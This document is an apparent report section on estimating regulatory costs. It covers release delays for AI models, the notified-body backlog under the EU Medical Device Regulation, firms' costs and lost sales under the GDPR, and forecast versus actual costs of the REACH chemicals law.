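Delay makes up 85% of the total cost. One extra day for every release adds $30 million, almost as much as a year of staff, evaluations and audits for the whole industry. The business-as-usual share affects the total far less. Without delay, the total would be $62 million if the developers would have done none of the work anyway, and $20 million, all for audits, if they would have done all of it. That difference is less than the cost of a day and a half of delay.

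The 60% figure also doesn't show differences between companies. Suppose five developers would have done 90% of the work anyway and the other five only 30%. The industry total is still $36.8 million, but the first five pay $2.42 million each and the others pay $4.94 million each.

The audit is the least certain of the direct costs. At $3,000 a day, $2 million buys about 667 days of an expert's time, or three people for a year. The Future Society's assumptions imply at most 57 expert days for its largest model, even after allowing for second evaluations. If an audit took 57 expert days, it would cost $171,000, and the total without delay would fall to about $18.5 million.

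The Future Society did not include the cost of delay, although its assumptions imply a long one. It expected a 10^26 model to need an average of 1.9 outside evaluations, each taking three months. If these ran one after another and started only when the model was finished, they would delay its release by 5.7 months. At the hypothetical $1 million a day, that would cost about $173 million, compared with roughly €410,000 for the evaluations. The true figure would be lower because developers can test early versions during training, but a memo that covers only fees and salaries can't be used to estimate how much lower.

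Current laws give little reason to expect a week's delay. SB 53 requires a transparency report before or at release and does not make the developer wait for a reply. An annual audit can take place between releases. For laws of this kind, $36.8 million is the better starting point. The $246.8 million estimate applies to a law that requires approval of each model before release. A break-even analysis, which calculates how much harm a rule must prevent to repay its cost, would give very different results for the two estimates.

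The $210 million is revenue the developers lose from the delay. Society loses less, because some customers buy from a competitor. If half of the lost revenue goes to rivals, that half is a transfer, and the social cost of the delay falls to $105 million and the total to $141.8 million. Some of the other half may come later, from customers who wait. The delayed company also saves the money it would have spent on computing power to serve customers that week, so lost revenue overstates its loss.

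How many sales a delayed developer loses to rivals depends on how many of them are delayed too. If the law delays only one of the ten developers at a time, customers can choose from the other nine. If it delays all ten in the same week, customers can turn only to older models or to developers the law doesn't cover, including foreign ones. A government that counts only domestic costs would treat sales that go abroad as a loss, although for the world as a whole they are a transfer.

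The $1 million a day leaves out any losses to customers. A hospital or software company that has to use a weaker model for a week gets less done, and the better model may have been worth much more to it than the price. Counting only the developers' lost revenue can therefore overstate the social cost of delay, because of the transfers, or understate it, if customers have no good substitute.

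## Delay and scarce assessors under the EU Medical Device Regulation

When a law requires firms to get an outside certificate before selling a product, their costs depend partly on how many assessors there are. The EU's Medical Device Regulation is an example that affects thousands of firms. Legislators adopted it in 2017, and in May 2021 it replaced directives from the 1990s on products ranging from sticking plasters to pacemakers. A sister regulation on laboratory tests took effect a year later. Makers of most low-risk devices certify their own products, but medium- and high-risk devices need a certificate from an outside assessor, called a notified body.

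The stricter law also requires notified bodies to seek authorisation again, and few have it when the law takes effect. Makers of products already on sale then need new certificates at the same time as makers of new products. Applications pile up, new products wait, and firms withdraw old products whose sales would not justify the effort. A count of hours per firm leaves out these effects. A file that needs 100 hours of an assessor's time could come back in three weeks or in two years, depending on how many files are ahead of it.

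### What the Commission forecast in 2012

The European Commission's *Impact assessment on the revision of the regulatory framework for medical devices* (2012) accompanied the original proposal. At the time, 78 notified bodies assessed devices, some far less thoroughly than others. Officials expected tighter requirements to reduce this number, and they treated the reduction as a saving because fewer bodies would need fewer inspectors. Their analysis of this change did not consider whether firms would wait longer for assessment.

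They used the Standard Cost Model to estimate paperwork costs. Registering firms and devices in a central database would cost €21.6 million, but ending separate national registrations would save between €81.6 million and €157.1 million. Notified bodies would spend at most €100,000 a year telling the authorities about new applications. The largest cost they priced was €170 million for reclassifying laboratory tests. They expected uniform rules to more than make up for higher compliance costs, and wrote that the old system's "flexibility, speed and low costs" would remain.

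The only delay officials considered was from an extra review. Under one option, authorities would have checked every certificate for certain types of device, which could have delayed a product by up to three months. Officials rejected this option because it would slow innovation, and chose case-by-case checks instead, about 50 a year.

They also estimated that inspecting a notified body before authorising it would take 36 working days, including preparation and follow-up. Authorisation has taken 1,041 days on average, according to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025). Both figures can be right because most of the 1,041 days were spent waiting. Checking that a body had corrected its faults took a median of 245 days, and the national authority's decision after the experts' final opinion took another 197. The most recent authorisation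 took 745 days.

The gap between forecast and outcome is not all the forecasters' fault, since legislators changed the proposal considerably before adopting it.

### Notified bodies and certificates since 2021

The best figures come from surveys of the notified bodies. The Commission ran these surveys until October 2022, then paid the Austrian National Public Health Institute to continue them with two consultancies, Areté and Civic Consulting. The institute's latest round, *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), covers all 53 bodies. Team-NB, the notified bodies' trade association, also publishes counts, but only for its members.

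The number of authorised bodies rose from 39 in March 2023 to 53 in February 2026, and 52 of those 53 may certify medical devices. Applications and certificates under the Medical Device Regulation grew as follows.

| Date | Applications to date | Certificates to date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 | 6,130 |
| October 2023 | 17,846 | 5,599 | 12,247 |
| October 2024 | 28,037 | 10,497 | 17,540 |
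| October 2025 | 33,107 | 17,507 | 15,600 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 | 14,888 |

(The total for applications fell in the last row because a few bodies changed how they count.)

Of the notified bodies, 62% take 13 to 18 months from contract signing to certify a quality management system alone, and 30% take 6 to 12 months. If the certificate also covers a product, 51% take 13 to 18 months, 31% take 19 to 24, and 10% take longer. Getting the contract signed can add to this, though it takes less than two months in 65% of cases.

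Notified bodies cause only part of the wait. In a survey round the Commission published in August 2025, 58% of the time was spent with the manufacturer and 42% with the notified body, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*. Only 14 of the 52 bodies said that more than half of the files they received were complete. In the round covering the end of 2025, the Austrian National Public Health Institute found that 48 bodies had received requests from manufacturers to submit files late, and 48 were accepting new clients.

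A shortage of assessors was the main bottleneck in the first years, but by 2026 this no longer seems to have been the case. Notified bodies gave a lack of resources as the reason for only 30 of the 524 refusals they explained. Specialist assessors may still be scarce, however. Few bodies are authorised to certify the most complex devices, such as powered implants, and a body that wants to widen its authorisation has to repeat the whole process.

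### A simple queue calculation

A rough estimate of the queue needs the number of files already waiting, the number of new applications a year and the number of certificates that assessors can issue a year:

files waiting at the end = files waiting at the start + applications − certificates

months to clear = 12 × files waiting ÷ certificates a year

The survey totals give these results for the period when the queue was growing and for the latest year.

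| | October 2022 to October 2024 | February 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting at the start | 6,130 | 16,312 |
| Applications a year | 9,959 | 4,409 |
| Certificates a year | 4,254 | 5,833 |
| Waiting at the end | 17,540 | 14,888 |
| Months to clear, with no new applications | 49 | 31 |

The calculation is crude. By February 2026 the bodies had refused 989 applications, which are no longer in the queue, and 9,724 were requests to change existing certificates. One application can also lead to several certificates, which makes the queue longer than the difference between applications and certificates suggests. The reported times of 13 to 24 months are a better guide to the delay a firm faces.

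Even so, a calculation like this would have been useful before the law took effect. Notified bodies had issued 25,034 certificates under the directives for medical devices. At 4,254 a year, replacing them all would take almost six years, but the Regulation at first gave firms only until May 2024, three years after it took effect. Some old products would have disappeared anyway, but the gap between six years and three was so large that the estimate did not need to be precise.

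At the end of 2025, notified bodies employed the equivalent of 4,897 full-time staff to assess medical devices and laboratory tests. They issued 6,661 certificates under the two regulations in the year to February 2026, or about 0.74 staff-years per certificate. This ratio overstates the work needed for a new certificate because the same staff also inspect existing clients.

### What the wait costs a firm

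A year's delay may lose a firm a year of sales or only postpone them. Suppose certification delays a hypothetical device by 15 months, and the device would earn €50,000 a month after production costs for three years, or €1.8 million in all. If a better device will replace it on a fixed date, the firm loses 15 months of earnings, or €750,000. If its sales last three years whenever they begin, the firm earns the same amount 15 months later, which at 8% a year costs it about €165,000.

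The product determines which case applies. In 2012 the industry told the Commission that an average device lasted 18 months before its successor replaced it, while heart valves and hip implants could stay the same for years. In either case, the wait in this example costs more than €75,532, the average fee for a first product certificate.

Certification also took time under the earlier directives, so only part of the wait is due to the Regulation, and the Commission has little comparable data for estimating that part. The firm's loss from the delay also differs from society's, as it does when an AI model is delayed.

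Fees are a small part of what manufacturers report spending. Notified bodies charged an average of €43,417 for the first certificate for one common type of quality management system. Manufacturers put the whole cost, including staff, documents and clinical data, at €641,878, though only 25 answered. They reported yearly upkeep of €73,244, close to the €71,400 that CEPS assumed for makers of AI. Their cost of obtaining the certificate is two to three times the CEPS estimate, partly because clinical data is expensive. A clinical evaluation costs from about €28,000 for reusable surgical instruments to €250,000 for the highest-risk devices.

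### Withdrawn devices and extended deadlines

Nobody knows how many devices firms have withdrawn because of the Regulation. The EU had no full register of devices before the Regulation and still lacks one, and Commission officials concluded that they could not credibly estimate the Regulation's own effect. Most of the evidence comes from manufacturers. Their trade association, MedTech Europe, found in 2022 that over half planned to cut their product ranges. In 2024 only 52% intended to move their orphan devices, those for rare conditions, to the new rules. According to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission also found that more than half of device companies had reduced their ranges.

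Some of these products would have been discontinued anyway, because manufacturers' reasons included low profits and devices reaching the end of their life. Since January 2025, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities before a supply interruption that could harm patients. The authorities had received about 40 warnings by the time of the evaluation, about a third of them for devices with no alternative. The surveys of intentions would suggest far more warnings, but the duty is new and covers only serious cases.

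Legislators prevented many forced withdrawals by moving the deadlines. In 2020 they delayed the Regulation's start by a year because of the pandemic. In 2023 they let firms keep selling devices certified under the directives, on certain conditions, until December 2027 for high-risk devices and December 2028 for medium-risk ones. They extended the deadlines for laboratory tests twice. These changes reduced the cost to firms but kept devices on sale that nobody had checked against the stricter rules. Firms that had hurried to comply had already spent money that their competitors could now spend later.

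### The proposed revision

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the Regulation. The changes include time limits for conformity assessments, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). If notified bodies account for 42% of certification time, a time limit on their work could shorten an 18-month certification by seven or eight months at most. In May 2026 the Commission adopted separate rules to make notified bodies more consistent.

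The Commission expects the revision to save €3.3 billion a year, including €2.4 billion in administrative costs, according to a summary by the European Parliament. The new costs estimated in the 2012 assessment total about €192 million. Even if all of them recurred every year, they would equal only 8% of the administrative savings the Commission now expects from loosening the rules. The comparison is rough, since the 2012 figures are for a different text and the €3.3 billion is itself a forecast. But the two estimates cannot both be close to the truth unless legislators added most of the burden after 2012.

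RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The member states have their own position, so they and Parliament still have to agree on a final text. TÜV-Verband, the German association of TÜV inspection companies, warned in *Medizinprodukte* that the member states' version would leave safety gaps by reducing independent checks. Its members sell such checks and would lose business, but they also know what the checks find.

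### The case for the Regulation

The old system had failed badly. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants for several years with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone its notified body had approved, harming thousands of women worldwide. Some metal-on-metal hip replacements and surgical meshes also proved unsafe. Commission officials blamed thin clinical evidence and weak supervision of notified bodies. In one case, after competitors complained, a government found that a notified body lacked the expertise to assess a new type of catheter and withdrew its authority to do so.

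Speed was part of the problem under the directives. European patients could get complex devices several years before Americans, but sometimes on too little evidence, and manufacturers later had to withdraw some of these products. Counting every month of delay as a cost makes sense only if the earlier products were safe. Manufacturers now complain about the effort that unannounced factory audits take, but these audits are one of the few checks that might have caught the wrong silicone in PIP's breast implants.

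The shortage of notified bodies was partly deliberate, because the Commission wanted weak ones to improve or leave. By October 2025, 51 were authorised for medical devices, and 45 of them had already worked under the earlier directives.

Evidence of safety gains is still limited. No scandal of the same size has emerged since 2017, but most devices on sale in those years were still certified under the old system. Authorities test more than eight times as many product samples as before. Manufacturers' reports of serious incidents rose by over 20% between 2022 and 2024, which could mean better reporting or more incidents.

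### How far the comparison with AI holds

Most makers of high-risk AI systems can assess their own products, so the AI Act should not produce 30,000 applications. The main exceptions are AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices, and remote biometric identification while harmonised standards are missing. When the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, it cited the missing standards and governments' failure so far to appoint authorities and assessors. If authorising an AI assessor took 745 days, a body that applied in December 2026 would be authorised in December 2028, a year after the first high-risk duties begin.

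The number of assessors needed depends heavily on how long each file takes. Suppose that 5% (an invented figure) of the 7,425 companies that the Commission thinks develop high-risk AI each need one outside certificate, which makes 371 files. CEPS assumed that each system takes 49 hours of a notified body's time, in which case about ten full-time assessors could deal with all the files in a year. At the 0.74 staff-years per certificate calculated above, the work would take 273 assessors. Governments could probably find ten AI specialists willing to work as assessors, but finding 273 would be much harder because AI companies want to hire the same people.

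AI systems also change faster than most devices. About 30% of applications under the Medical Device Regulation were for changes to existing certificates, and the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. The Act exempts changes that the supplier planned and included in the original assessment, but a supplier cannot always predict what its next model will need. If each update took 13 to 18 months to certify, a supplier that built a new version every six months would always be selling a version two or three behind its latest.

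## Costs of the GDPR beyond the compliance budget

Paperwork hours don't include the time a firm spends waiting for an assessor or the business it gives up. A shop that stops emailing former customers because its lawyer can't say whether their consent is still valid spends almost nothing on compliance, but it loses the sales those emails would have brought in. The GDPR has applied since May 2018 to firms that handle the personal data of people in the EU. Economists have data on firms from before and after that date, so they can estimate such losses.

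### The saving the Commission expected

When the European Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012, it estimated in its impact assessment that the law would reduce firms' administrative burden by a net total of about €2.3 billion a year. Each member state had turned a 1995 directive into its own data protection law, so a chain with shops in five countries had to follow five laws. The GDPR would replace these national laws with a single regulation.

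Officials calculated the saving with the Standard Cost Model. They assumed that adapting to one more country's law cost a firm €5,000, for ten hours of legal work (€2,500), translation (€2,000) and ten hours of clerical work (€500). They also assumed that a firm would repeat this every five years, at an average of €1,000 a year for each country. They estimated that 926,272 firms had establishments in other member states, many of them in four or more, which brought the total to €2.9 billion a year.

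The estimate of the number of firms is sensitive to its assumptions. Officials started with 21 million EU firms and assumed that 42% of them handled personal data. Surveys had found that 21% of retailers sold to consumers in other EU countries, and officials guessed that half of these also had an establishment there. The 21% came from a survey of firms with more than ten employees, but officials also applied it to smaller firms, which make up about 92% of all firms. If no firm with fewer than ten employees had a foreign establishment, the €2.9 billion would fall to about €240 million.

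The legal fees also look high. The Commission consulted a panel of 383 small firms. Of the 63 that reported what they had paid for data protection advice, only 18 had paid more than €700. Advice on a foreign law probably costs more than advice on a website's privacy page, but perhaps not several times more.

The new duties would offset part of the saving. The annex's inputs give these figures for the first year:

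| Change | Effect on firms' costs |
|---|---|
| One law instead of many | −€2,911m |
| No more routine notifications to authorities | −€130m |
| Clearer privacy notices (one-off) | +€882m |
| Gathering proof of compliance, every three years | +€582m |
| More reports of data breaches | +€20m |
| Net | −€1,557m |

The annex lists the €1.56 billion as an annual saving, although that figure is net of a cost that firms pay only once. Without that cost, the saving is about €2.4 billion, close to the figure in the main text.

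Both totals cover only duties to provide information. Officials estimated the cost of some other duties separately. The proposal required every firm with more than 250 employees to have a data protection officer, who supervises how the organisation handles personal data. Officials assumed, without supporting data, that 90% of the 40,000 firms this large already had one. The other 4,000 would pay €80,000 each, or €320 million a year. If 72% of the large firms had needed to hire someone, the cost would have cancelled out the whole €2.3 billion saving.

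Officials estimated that each data protection impact assessment, which firms must write before risky uses of data, would cost €14,000 to €149,000. They did not estimate how many firms would have to write one, so there is no total. They expected greater trust to increase online sales and thought the stricter rules might discourage some foreign firms from doing business in the EU, but they did not estimate the size of either effect.

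The European Commission's own review board, in its opinion on a draft of the GDPR impact assessment, asked officials to set out the expected costs and benefits clearly (European Commission, 2012). Years later, Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* that the GDPR assessment had counted the savings from harmonisation and disregarded the costs of complying. He thought the Commission had made a similar mistake with the AI Act by underestimating its costs. Voss overlooked the GDPR assessment's separate estimates for data protection officers and data protection impact assessments, but he was right that the headline saving leaves those costs out.

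### British and Dutch estimates of the same proposal

The British government disagreed with the Commission about whether the law would save money. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Call for Evidence on the European Commission's data protection proposals* (2012) summarises the 143 responses to a consultation, after which the ministry put the net cost to the UK at £100 million to £360 million a year. Justice minister Helen Grant said the Commission had overestimated the benefits of harmonisation and considered only administrative costs, according to Out-Law's *Businesses would face extra costs, not make savings from data protection reforms*.

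Some of the largest items appear in the UK Ministry of Justice's *Government response to Justice Select Committee's opinion* (2013):

- £30 million to £180 million for data protection officers in about 42,000 small and medium-sized firms
- £12 million to £37 million for answering people who ask to see their data, because requests would rise by 25% to 40% once firms could no longer charge a fee
- £8 million to £28 million for the British data protection authority

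Most of the disagreement over data protection officers in smaller firms is about how many firms would be covered. The British figures work out at roughly £700 to £4,300 per firm, compared with the Commission's €1,000. But the Commission expected only 9,800 small and medium-sized firms in the whole EU to need this kind of help, less than a quarter of the number the ministry expected in Britain alone. The ministry was also arguing for a looser directive at the time, so a high figure suited its position.

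*Summary and conclusions*, by the Dutch consultancy SIRA Consulting, estimates a far larger increase for the Netherlands. It puts the cost to Dutch firms at €72.5 million under the existing law and €1.13 billion to €1.47 billion under the proposal. The costs SIRA classed as administrative burden would fall slightly, from €1.7 million to €1.5 million, and nearly all the cost was in other duties.

The €344 million gap between SIRA's low and high estimates comes from a single article, which required firms to document how they process data. SIRA could not tell what the article would mean in practice, while the Commission had treated the register of processing as routine administration that would add no burden. Both were guessing at the business-as-usual share, and that assumption changed the estimated cost by at least €344 million in one medium-sized country.

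### What firms said they spent

There are no official statistics on what firms spent to comply with the GDPR. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) cites surveys that suggest $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. The surveys came from the consultancy Accenture and from an annual report by the consultancy EY and a professional association for privacy staff. Consultancies sell advice on the GDPR, so they gain if firms think compliance is a big job.

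Jiménez Hernández's slides on the same research give the same two numbers, but in euros. He labels them "fixed and variable", which mixes one-off and recurring costs, so nobody can work out from them what a firm pays in its fifth year.

The survey's figure of $1.7 million per firm can't describe ordinary firms. The GDPR affects more than 20 million firms, almost all of them small. If each had spent that much, the total would be $34 trillion, around twice the EU's annual output. The survey must have reached unusually large or data-heavy businesses.

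Part of the spending would have happened without the GDPR. The Commission's 2012 assessment cites a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, which found that large multinationals were already spending an average of €2.5 million a year on data protection and related duties. Attributing a firm's whole privacy budget to the GDPR therefore overstates the regulation's cost, because the budget includes the cost of complying with the previous law.

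### Web traffic and sales

Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver (2024), in *Regulating Privacy Online*, studied 1,084 online firms that used Adobe's software to record visits and sales, comparing 2018 with 2017 to allow for seasonal changes. After the GDPR took effect, the page views and revenue that Adobe recorded from EU users fell by 12%. In *Balancing act*, a brief for the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, Goldberg puts the fall in recorded revenue at about $9,000 a week.

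Much of that money may never have been lost, because visitors who refuse consent disappear from the records but can still buy something. The researchers used the visits that were still recorded to separate missing data from real losses. Revenue per recorded visit rose, which suggests that the missing visitors were less valuable customers than those who remained. From this they estimated that between 0.6% and 11.7% of users had refused consent. If the higher figure is right, refusals explain nearly all of the 12% fall and real revenue dropped by only 0.4%, or about $360 a week, but if the lower figure is right, most of the fall was a real loss.

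The comparison with 2017 can't rule out other changes in 2018. The firms were also larger than most, with average recorded revenue of about $36 million a year.

*The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021) found a smaller drop in visits, 3.37% for e-commerce sites after 18 months, and estimated that the average site lost over $7 million. The researchers extrapolated this loss by assuming that 1.91% of visits end in a purchase and that a purchase averages $105.99, so each lost visit costs $2.02. The loss was smaller if most of the people who stopped visiting weren't planning to buy anything.

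Every study of the GDPR's effect on web traffic faces the problem that the law may also have changed how traffic was recorded. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) compares data from the traffic-tracking company SimilarWeb with externally certified German data for 65 websites. It estimates that after three months the GDPR had cut page views by 3.47% in the certified data and by 1.30% in SimilarWeb's, a difference that was not statistically significant. That is reassuring, although a comparison of only 65 sites could easily miss a moderate recording error.

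### Data storage and computing

The costs extend beyond websites. Demirer and colleagues used monthly records from a large cloud-computing provider, covering tens of thousands of firms from 2015 to 2021. They compared EU firms with American firms in the same industry that did business only in the United States, so anything that changed cloud use equally in both places cancels out. Two years after the GDPR took effect, EU firms were storing 26% less data and using 15% less computing than the comparison implied.

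To express this as a cost, the researchers modelled how firms combine data with computing. They found that the two are poor substitutes, since a firm with less data also has less to process. They then estimated how much more expensive data would have to become to explain the change in what firms bought, after allowing for changes in cloud prices. The implied increase was 22% on average and 28% for software firms. It covers security, record-keeping and the risk of fines.

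Data is a small part of most firms' costs, so total production costs rose by only 0.62% in software, 0.16% in services and 0.08% in manufacturing. The increase comes to €18.1 billion a year across EU firms in those industries. This total is a rough calculation that relies partly on other researchers' estimates of how much firms spend on information technology.

The results were similar when the researchers excluded firms with several cloud providers, and when they looked only at start-ups, which rarely own servers. This suggests that they don't come from EU firms moving their data to another provider or to their own machines. The results were also similar when the researchers excluded web services, so cookie banners can't explain them.

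If European and American firms' use of data would have diverged after 2018 for some unrelated reason, the model's estimate of the GDPR's effect would wrongly include that difference. California's privacy law took effect in January 2020 and probably raised costs for some of the American firms, which would make the estimate too low. The study also excludes multinationals and doesn't measure effects on innovation.

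The €18.1 billion cost is about eight times the saving that the Commission forecast. The difference between the two overstates the forecasting error, because the forecast covered only paperwork and legislators changed the proposal before adopting it in 2016. Adding the survey figures to the €18.1 billion would count some spending twice, because the implied price of data already includes part of what firms reported spending on security and records.

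In 2022, Chen, Frey and Presidente estimated the GDPR's effect on profits and sales using data on firms in 61 countries. They compared firms according to how much their industry sold to the EU, and found that exposure to the GDPR lowered profits by about 8% and sales by about 2%. Their estimates cover all the ways the GDPR affects profits and sales, including through staff time and lost customers. But they may also include the effects of anything else that hurt exporters to Europe after 2018, such as weak European demand, and measuring exposure by industry misses differences between firms in the same industry.

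### Unclear rules and large fines

The GDPR often doesn't tell firms exactly what to do. One article requires "appropriate" measures that take into account the state of the art, the cost and the risks. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a firm's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. A firm that faces such a fine and can't tell where the legal limit lies has a reason to stay well inside it and give up activities that the law may allow. The British government warned in January 2013 that excessive fines could lead to over-spending on compliance and discourage start-ups.

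A hypothetical example shows how strong the incentive to stop tracking can be. A website with worldwide revenue of €100 million, €2 million of it from the EU, earns €50,000 a year by tracking its EU visitors. The maximum fine is €20 million, so tracking stops being worthwhile once the chance of that fine exceeds 0.25% a year. If the site earned all its revenue in the EU and made €2.5 million a year from tracking, that chance would have to exceed 12.5% a year.

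Real websites behaved roughly this way. Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver counted the outside companies, such as advertising networks, that 27,000 sites shared visitors' data with. The number fell sharply when the law took effect, and sites with fewer EU users tended to cut more. (The cuts also left the largest vendors with a bigger share of the market.)

The caution faded, however, and by the end of 2018 the number of vendors had recovered. Sites in countries with a reputation for lenient regulators were quicker to add vendors back. SIEPR's brief treats this recovery as non-compliance. An estimate based on the first months, or one that assumed full compliance, would have overstated the lasting cost.

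Over-compliance is hard to prove, since that requires knowing what the law demands. Some of the vendors that sites dropped were probably breaking it.

### What the law gained

Much of what these studies count as a loss is also what the law was meant to achieve. For example, a firm that stores 26% less data has less for thieves to steal.

Researchers have mostly studied the GDPR's costs. Databases record firms' revenue but not the value of not being tracked. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, concludes that work on the law's market effects primarily measures economic and competitive outcomes and rarely the law's stated objectives. MSI (2023), a marketing research institute, found a lot of research on unintended consequences but very little on benefits to consumers or the security of their data.

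The best evidence that privacy improved comes from website trackers. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) compares publishers subject to the law with those that were not, using 32 months of data on 294 publishers. The GDPR reduced the number of trackers, especially those that collect and share personal data, but made little difference to the analytics tools that publishers use to count visitors. The data runs to December 2019, so the privacy gain seems to have lasted longer than the early cuts in vendors.

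Such gains are harder to price. In 2025 the French data protection authority estimated that the duty to tell people when their data has leaked had prevented €585 million to €1.4 billion in losses from identity theft across the EU. This leaves out other crimes, the GDPR's other duties, and any value people place on privacy for its own sake. For comparison, €18.1 billion is roughly €40 a year for each person in the EU.

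### Lessons for estimates of AI laws

An estimate for an AI law should include the cost of what firms might stop doing, even if the figure is rough. Suppose, for illustration, that withdrawing a high-risk product costs its supplier and customers a combined €200,000 a year. If 500 companies each withdrew one product, the cost would be €100 million a year, the low end of what the Commission expected all the AI Act's duties on suppliers to cost. Those companies would make up only about 7% of the 7,425 that the Commission thinks develop high-risk systems.

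People could have asked these questions about the GDPR in advance. The European Parliament's *Data Protection Review* (2012) was a rapid study of how the proposal might affect innovation. One of its topics was cloud computing, where Demirer and colleagues later found large changes.

Estimators should also expect firms to do more than the law requires while its meaning is unclear. They can show this by giving two cost totals, one with official guidance and one without. In its 2025 staff paper, the European Commission reports that companies often want clarity about digital rules more than changes to their wording. The paper also lists guidelines the Commission plans to publish for the AI Act, including on which systems count as high-risk. If guidance lowers the total by more than it costs to write, legislators have a reason to publish it before the duties begin.

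Measuring how a regulation affects firms requires data from before they start to adapt. Demirer and colleagues had such data for the GDPR because their records began in 2015, a year before the EU adopted it. The AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to stand-alone systems eight months before they apply to AI inside regulated products, so the second group could serve as a comparison for the first during those months. But the Act became law in 2024, and some suppliers have presumably changed their plans already.

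The data also has to come from a source that the law won't alter, unlike Adobe's records. A survey of what is on sale now, with prices and release dates in the EU and in a few countries without such a law, would include products that suppliers withdraw before the law applies. The EU database of high-risk systems will omit those products, because suppliers will enter their products only once the duty to register applies.

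## How forecasts for chemicals and environmental rules compared with actual costs

REACH, the EU's 2006 law on chemicals, requires much the same kind of work as the AI Act. A company that makes or imports a chemical has to gather evidence of its hazards, run any missing tests and send the file to an EU agency. The deadlines for chemicals already on sale were 2010 for the largest volumes, 2013 for medium ones and 2018 for small ones. The Commission published a cost forecast in 2003 and, unusually for a regulator, later surveyed companies on what they had spent.

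### What people forecast for REACH

In January 2003 a British minister cited a study for the Commission that put the direct cost at €1.4 billion to €7 billion, depending on the assumptions (Hansard, 2003). By October the Commission had settled on €2.3 billion over 11 years. It reached this figure by adding €1.25 billion for testing, €500 million for preparing the files, €300 million for fees, €250 million for safety data sheets and €100 million for applications to keep using the most dangerous chemicals, then subtracting €100 million for chemicals sold in very small amounts.

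The Commission had reached that figure partly by weakening the law. In a memo, the European Commission (2003) said the revised proposal would cost over €10 billion less than the draft it had put online for comment that year. Reuters reported a much smaller fall, from €3.6 billion. The two starting points must cover different costs, and Reuters described its figure as the cost of registering and testing alone.

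Companies that use chemicals would also pay if a supplier raised prices or dropped a product. Reuters reported that the European Commission expected a total cost of €2.8 billion to €5.2 billion with these companies included. The Commission admitted that views on these users "differ strongly".

Studies commissioned by industry forecast far larger losses. In 2002 the consultancy Arthur D. Little, working for the German industry federation BDI, estimated that in the worst case Germany alone would lose 6.4% of national output and 2.35 million jobs. Mercer, a consultancy working for the French chemical industry, estimated that France would lose up to about 3% of output. Germany's 6.4% was equivalent to well over €100 billion a year, while the Commission's estimate of €2.3 billion covered the whole EU for 11 years.

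Testing costs can't produce a loss of that size, so nearly all of it had to come from companies further down the supply chain. Suppose a manufacturer earns €20,000 a year from a pigment and would have to spend €150,000 to register it. The manufacturer drops the pigment, which a paint company uses in a product with sales of €5 million. If the paint company can switch to a pigment that costs it €10,000 more a year, the loss is small. If it can't find a substitute, it may lose all €5 million in sales. A study that assumes few substitutes for thousands of chemicals will therefore estimate losses large enough to measure as a percentage of GDP.

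Both studies also assessed earlier plans than the one the Commission proposed, and their sponsors wanted a weaker law. Researchers at Tufts University, by contrast, put testing costs at €3.5 billion, over 50% more than the Commission's estimate, but thought that indirect costs would be only one and a half times the direct ones. The environmental news site edie noted that the Tufts findings differed wildly from the latest Arthur D. Little study. KPMG's *REACH* (2005) tried to move beyond the dispute by using case studies of particular industries, such as cars and flexible packaging, and assumptions about testing costs that the parties had agreed on beforehand.

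### What REACH cost

The European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018) compares the forecast with later company surveys. The forecasts below are in 2011 prices, and the 2013 forecast is the difference between two of the Commission's rounded totals.

| Deadline | Yearly volume per company | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Over 1,000 tonnes | €1.15bn | €2.1bn |
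| 2013 | 100–1,000 tonnes | about €0.55bn | €0.46bn |
| 2018 | 10–100 tonnes | €0.58bn | up to €1.14bn |
| 2018 | 1–10 tonnes | €0.30bn | €0.23bn |

Meeting the first two registration deadlines cost €2.3 billion to €2.6 billion against a forecast of €1.7 billion, an overrun of 35% to 53%. The Commission quotes only the 35%. Including the 2018 figures, the total is €3.7 billion to €4 billion, against a forecast of €2.6 billion. The 2018 figures are estimates made before that year's deadline. They are probably too high, because officials had expected companies to register about 30,000 chemicals and the EU's chemicals agency counted only about 21,500 after the last deadline.

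Legislators caused part of the overrun by requiring companies that registered the same chemical to share their data, a duty the Commission had not proposed. They wanted to avoid repeating tests on animals. The companies had to join a forum for each chemical, and those with old studies could charge the others for access. Companies argued over how much each should pay, and in January 2016 new rules took effect to make the charges fairer and more transparent.

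The Commission attributes the 2010 gap to these charges, because companies reported them as costs although one company's payment is another's income. The charges can explain only part of the €950 million gap. A study for the Commission assumed that they made up 11% of registration costs, which would be about €230 million for 2010.

A better explanation for the rest of the overrun is that the forecast relied on computer models that weren't ready. Officials had assumed that companies could replace many tests with these models, which predict a chemical's toxicity from its structure. Companies used them much less than expected, though they avoided some tests by using data on similar chemicals. Elsewhere in the same report, the Commission calls the limited use of these models the main reason for the overrun.

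Some costs came later because many companies had submitted incomplete files. In decisions issued between 2009 and 2016, the agency requested 1,907 missing items of important test data, which cost about €200 million to supply. The Commission regards this as part of the cost of registration, but a survey taken in 2011 would have missed most of it.

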